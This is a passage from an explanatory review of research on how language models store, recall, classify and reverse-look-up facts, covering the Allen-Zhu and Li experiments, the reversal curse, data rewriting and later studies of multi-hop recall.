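The models did worse on rare facts, as expected. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Rewording the questions made no significant difference, so the failures didn't depend on one particular wording. When the thinking-optimized models wrote a chain of thought first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

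The study can't confirm the cause, because page visits are only a rough measure of how many different wordings of a fact appear on the web, and the passage before a fact may make that fact easier to guess.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, controlled the wording directly. They continued training models of up to 32 billion weights on 36 recent papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. Each model was trained on the same total amount of relevant text, either as repeated copies of the original documents, as paraphrases, or as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers based on the same material.

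In a test that closely copied normal pretraining, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.2% on multiple-choice questions about the facts after repetition, 37.5% with paraphrases, and 42.3% with recast versions alone. Paraphrasing helped mainly when the model processed few examples per update, as in Part 3.1. Allen-Zhu and Li kept that number fixed, so it can't explain the jump from 9.7% to 96.6%, but simple rewording may help much less at the scale of commercial training. Lee and colleagues also point out that new research lacks the explanations and discussions that surround established knowledge.

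### Rewriting the training data

Allen-Zhu and Li advised developers in 2023 to have a small model rewrite rare but important text before pretraining. Rewriting has since become common. Wang and Renda call it "a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora" in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026). *BeyondWeb* (2025), which promotes its developers' data-curation platform, describes rewritten web text as part of the process behind a 7-trillion-token dataset for a commercial model. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces a rewritten dataset of 486 billion tokens.

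The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, ran a comparison similar to the one in Part 3.1 on an early version of its trillion-weight model. The model scored 23.76% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, after training on the original Wikipedia text ten times. It scored 27.39% after training on one rewritten version ten times, and 28.94% after training on ten different rewritten versions once each. The improvement is small compared with the one in Part 3.1, perhaps because a model trained on the web has already seen plenty of varied text. For the final model, the team rewrote each large body of text at most twice.

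Most other studies measure general performance rather than recall of particular facts, so the gains they report may come partly from cleaner prose. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese text, rewriting good sources raised a 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark score by 3.4 points, while rewriting poor ones raised it by only 0.5.

The gains also do not depend on knowledge transferred from a stronger model. Lee and colleagues found no link between the rewriting model's knowledge and how well models learned from its rewrites. Wang and Renda had models rewrite their own pretraining data and trained new models of the same size on the result. At every size up to 3 billion weights, the new models did better than the best model trained on the original text alone.

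## Using stored facts: classification, comparison and reverse lookup

A model trained on varied biographies can answer a direct question about where Anya works. In Part 3.2 of the series, *Knowledge Manipulation* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether such a model can also classify that fact, compare it with the same kind of fact about someone else, or work back from it to the person. They started from a model trained on five reworded and reshuffled biographies of each person. It correctly gave nearly 100% of birth dates and 98% of majors, so few of its failures on harder questions could be due to missing facts.

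### Classification and comparison

The simplest question was whether someone was born in an even month. Another was whether one person was born later in the year than a second person. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave each of the 100 majors a made-up "luckiness" score, from 0 for Computer Science to 99 for Music, and asked which of two people had the luckier major. The biographies never mention luckiness, so the model had to learn the scores from its fine-tuning questions. It was tested on people who didn't appear in those questions.

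The model either answered immediately or first wrote down the facts it needed, as in "October; September. No." The 124-million-weight model scored as follows:

| Question | People in the fine-tuning questions | Guessing | Immediate answer | With the written step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
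| Whose birth month is later? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the major's score modulo 5? | 50,000 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much is it luckier? | 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

With the written step, accuracy depends almost entirely on recalling the fact. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, the model wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it always classified a correct month correctly and otherwise guessed, its accuracy would be

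$$0.910 + 0.090 \times 0.5 = 0.955$$

That is close to the model's score of 94.2%. Subtracting one birth month from another requires two correct months. The same calculation predicts 64.2% accuracy on that task, and the model scored 61.5%. So once the model has written "October", it rarely misclassifies the month as odd.

Training with written steps did little to improve the answers the model gave without them. When half of the fine-tuning examples included the step, accuracy without it rose only from 53.9% to 55.0% on the luckier-major comparison. First fine-tuning the model on direct questions about the facts also made little difference.

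Allen-Zhu and Li somewhat overstate the failure, since "very inefficient" describes their results better than "unable". They write that ranking majors barely beats guessing even with 2.5 million training samples, but in their larger experiment accuracy reached about 70%. Only subtracting the scores stayed near chance. The small model also learned to classify months without writing them down, though it needed questions about tens of thousands of people to learn a rule that covers 12 months.

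The same model could give the luckiness score of a person's major 91.7% of the time without writing the major first, but it gave the remainder modulo 5 only 31.6% of the time. Giving a stored fact a new label seems much easier than learning that 20 unrelated majors share an answer.

The order of the training text also affected simple retrieval. When every biography gave the employer before the work city, the model did well if asked for the employer and then the city, but much worse if asked for the city first. It could give a full birth date but still fail to give the year alone, which comes last in "October 2, 1996".

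### Finding a person from the facts

The models failed more completely at inverse search, in which Allen-Zhu and Li gave some or all of a person's attributes and asked for the name. The biographies had always begun with the name. Some of these questions have several right answers, since 100,000 people share 67,200 possible birth dates. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns more generally that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always produce a valid inverse. But the easiest version supplied all six attributes, which almost always identify one person, and asked only for a first name.

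Accuracy stayed close to zero when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into pretraining, switched to the Llama and Mistral designs, used models 5.5 times larger, and trained on 50 times as many people. It improved only when they rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the first mention of the name. Repeating the full name in every sentence didn't help, probably because the model could predict each later mention by copying the first.

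The training objective explains most of this. For a biography with a name $a$ followed by attributes $b$, next-token training minimizes

$$-\log p(a) - \log p(b \mid a)$$

This rewards the model for predicting the attributes from the name. It never rewards predicting the name from the attributes, $p(a \mid b)$. In principle the forward facts determine the answer through Bayes' rule:

$$p(a \mid b) = \frac{p(b \mid a)\,p(a)}{\sum_{a'} p(b \mid a')\,p(a')}$$

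But the sum runs over everyone in the dataset, so to use the rule, the model would have to check the attributes against 100,000 names before writing the first token of its answer. Nothing in its training would lead it to learn a shortcut.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported the same failure a few days before Part 3.2 appeared. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given a description, the model named the person 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but never if they had put the name first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Adding paraphrases, or other facts stated in both orders, to the training data didn't help. Berglund and colleagues call the weight update "myopic", because it depends only on predicting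 the second item from the first.

### What larger models can do

Both teams found similar gaps in GPT-4 in 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases. Berglund and colleagues then tested the 1,573 child-parent pairs it had supplied by asking for the parent's child, and GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of them, even with ten attempts.

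GPT-4 also did poorly on classification. Allen-Zhu and Li chose 4,779 people from Wikipedia whose birthdays GPT-4 gave correctly 99% of the time. When it had to answer immediately whether each person was born in an even month, it was right 50.7% of the time. It correctly identified which of two people was born first in 81.6% of pairs, but in only 52.3% when both were born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the drop reflects fewer training examples. A simpler explanation is that when two births are decades apart, a rough idea of each person's era is enough to order them.

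They concluded from these results that the limits may be inherent to generative language models and "not easily overcome by scaling". The version published at ICLR 2025 adds that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B still failed on their counterexamples in October 2024, as did Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 later. Those were individual examples, so they don't show how often the newer models failed.

The prediction about scaling has proved wrong for well-known facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models that had to answer immediately on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of these two-step questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Adding two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, is surely no easier than telling whether one recalled month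 is even, yet Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on such sums and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%.

Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround that may have let some hidden reasoning through. The model scored 60% with filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question, which gives it more computation but no intermediate result. Without filler it scored 46%. Opus 4 beat the newer Opus 4.5 on the two-step questions, so progress hasn't been uniform, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from size and how much from better training.

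Newly learned facts are harder to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. This experiment is the closer parallel to Part 3.2, where the model learned about each person only from a handful of biographies.

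Reverse lookup has improved much less. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (*The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, 2026) used ordinary fine-tuning to teach Gemma 3 4B facts stated in one direction, and its accuracy in the other direction was near 0%. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, 2026) did the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed even with 16 attempts.

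They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to search its memory in a long chain of thought. On syllogisms, which require combining two separately learned facts, it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. Direct reversal remained difficult, but the model sometimes succeeded by going through candidates one at a time. Asked which free-diver swam with the Kraken, it recalled a series of fictional celebrities (a hoverboard racer, an astronaut, a choreographer) and checked each description against the question.

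In effect, the model worked through the names in Bayes' rule one by one, using only forward facts. That is feasible with the 120 names in this dataset, but not with 100,000. Even with 120, the model often missed the right name or misjudged a match, so its accuracy on a single attempt stayed low. Chaudhry and colleagues had also trained it to produce names from the dataset at random, because it can't check a name it never generates.

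The problem is less visible with famous people and events, because the web usually describes them in both orders. Thinking also helps with real facts. In the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, it raised the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro could recall from 74.3% to 88.7%. These figures combine forward and reversed questions, so they don't show how much of the gain came from reverse lookup.

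### Remedies for reverse lookup

The most direct remedy is to train on text in both orders. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each passage twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that collecting more text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare however large the collection is, and a rare fact may never appear in the other order.

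*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with a controlled study in which training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. It attributes the reversal failure to left-to-right training and finds that the models did understand inverse relations.

A second approach hides some words in a sentence and trains the model to restore them. With this method, Coda-Forno and colleagues raised Gemma's reverse accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45.0%. When they never hid the name, accuracy fell back to zero, so the model must be trained to predict the name. They also compared the model's internal activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them about as different as those for unrelated facts. The training seems to have stored the reverse as a separate entry rather than giving the model one fact it can use in both directions, although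 their linear probe could have missed a more complicated connection.

If left-to-right training is the cause, models trained another way should do better, and some do. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% reverse accuracy for GLM, which learns partly by filling in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. But *DiffER* (2026) found large gaps in the accuracy of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in any order. After training on "A is whose child? B", LLaDA correctly answered 83.3% of questions with the same wording, 13.3% of those asking whose parent B is, and 0.3% of those asking who B's child is. It scored only 6.2% on "Who is A's parent?", even though that question runs in the original direction. So left-to-right training can't be the whole explanation, and unfamiliar wording can lower accuracy as much as reversed order does.

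Developers can also avoid the problem without changing how the model stores facts. A search tool can add the relevant document to the prompt, and models easily reverse relations stated there. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents, because GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one using only forward lookups: it recalled the given verse's number, subtracted one and recited the verse with that number. *RECALL* (2025) describes a related effect, in which passages that recur in the training text link back to the words before them.

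### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

Allen-Zhu and Li emphasize that their finding applies to stored facts, not to reasoning in general. GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two numbers up to 12 was even without writing the sum. The iGSM models worked out which quantities a problem required before writing the first step. But models of similar size struggled with a single simple operation on a fact they could recite perfectly.

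Reversal shows the same contrast. When Berglund and colleagues put the invented facts in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size reversed 97–100% of them, including one with only 350 million weights.

Writing down a stored fact probably helps because the fact becomes part of the prompt. To answer immediately, the model must find "October" and classify it in a single pass through its layers. If it writes "October" first, it can classify the word in a separate pass. That would also explain why models trained to think before answering do much better at combining facts.

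Models can struggle to reason over a prompt, though. In Part 4.2 of the series (2026), Allen-Zhu trained models of up to 8 billion weights on at least a trillion tokens of web text. He then gave them prompts that listed three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of one of the other people, nearly every model scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the best reached about 50%. These models had no fine-tuning, whereas the iGSM models had trained only on problems with linked quantities. Allen-Zhu recommends including such reasoning examples early in pretraining, so a model apparently has to learn this skill too.

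### Is the knowledge bound to its original form?

These results may mean that a model's knowledge stays tied to the form in which it read the facts. Reverse lookup is the best evidence for this. The model has all the information it needs to identify Anya, and it can use the same information when it appears in a prompt, but it can't recall her name from her attributes. The DiffER result suggests that access to a fact can depend as much on its wording as on its direction.

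Classification and comparison are weaker evidence. The model can write down the fact on request almost perfectly and then answer correctly, so the fact is not available only inside a biography. The model has difficulty retrieving a fact and operating on it in one pass. Greenblatt's results show that this difficulty shrinks in larger, better-trained models, at least for common facts.

Order affects human recall too. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several psychology studies in which backward recall was harder. But they know of no human effect as stark as the one in their experiment, where learning a fact in one direction did not help the model recall it in the other. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually name her when asked who the first woman in space was.

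Allen-Zhu and Li accept that inverse search can be hard for people, and few readers of *Pride and Prejudice* could recite the sentence before a given one. They therefore added tasks they expected people to find easy. In one, GPT-4 had to fill in a missing character in each of 2,244 common four-character Chinese idioms. It restored the last character 90.6% of the time but the first only 17.6%. They estimate that someone with a Chinese middle-school education would get the first character right over 80% of the time. In a similar test with well-known pairs of lines from Chinese poems, GPT-4 supplied the second line 66.5% of the time and the first 7.3%. The comparison with people is plausible, but the 80% figure is an estimate, not a measurement. People also see all four characters of an idiom at once and may have practised filling in any of them, while GPT-4 learned to predict text from left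 to right.

They also argue that people can classify a stored fact "mentally", while a model has to write it down. That comparison seems less fair, because a person asked whether a friend was born in an even month will probably think "October" before answering, and a model's chain of thought may serve much the same purpose.
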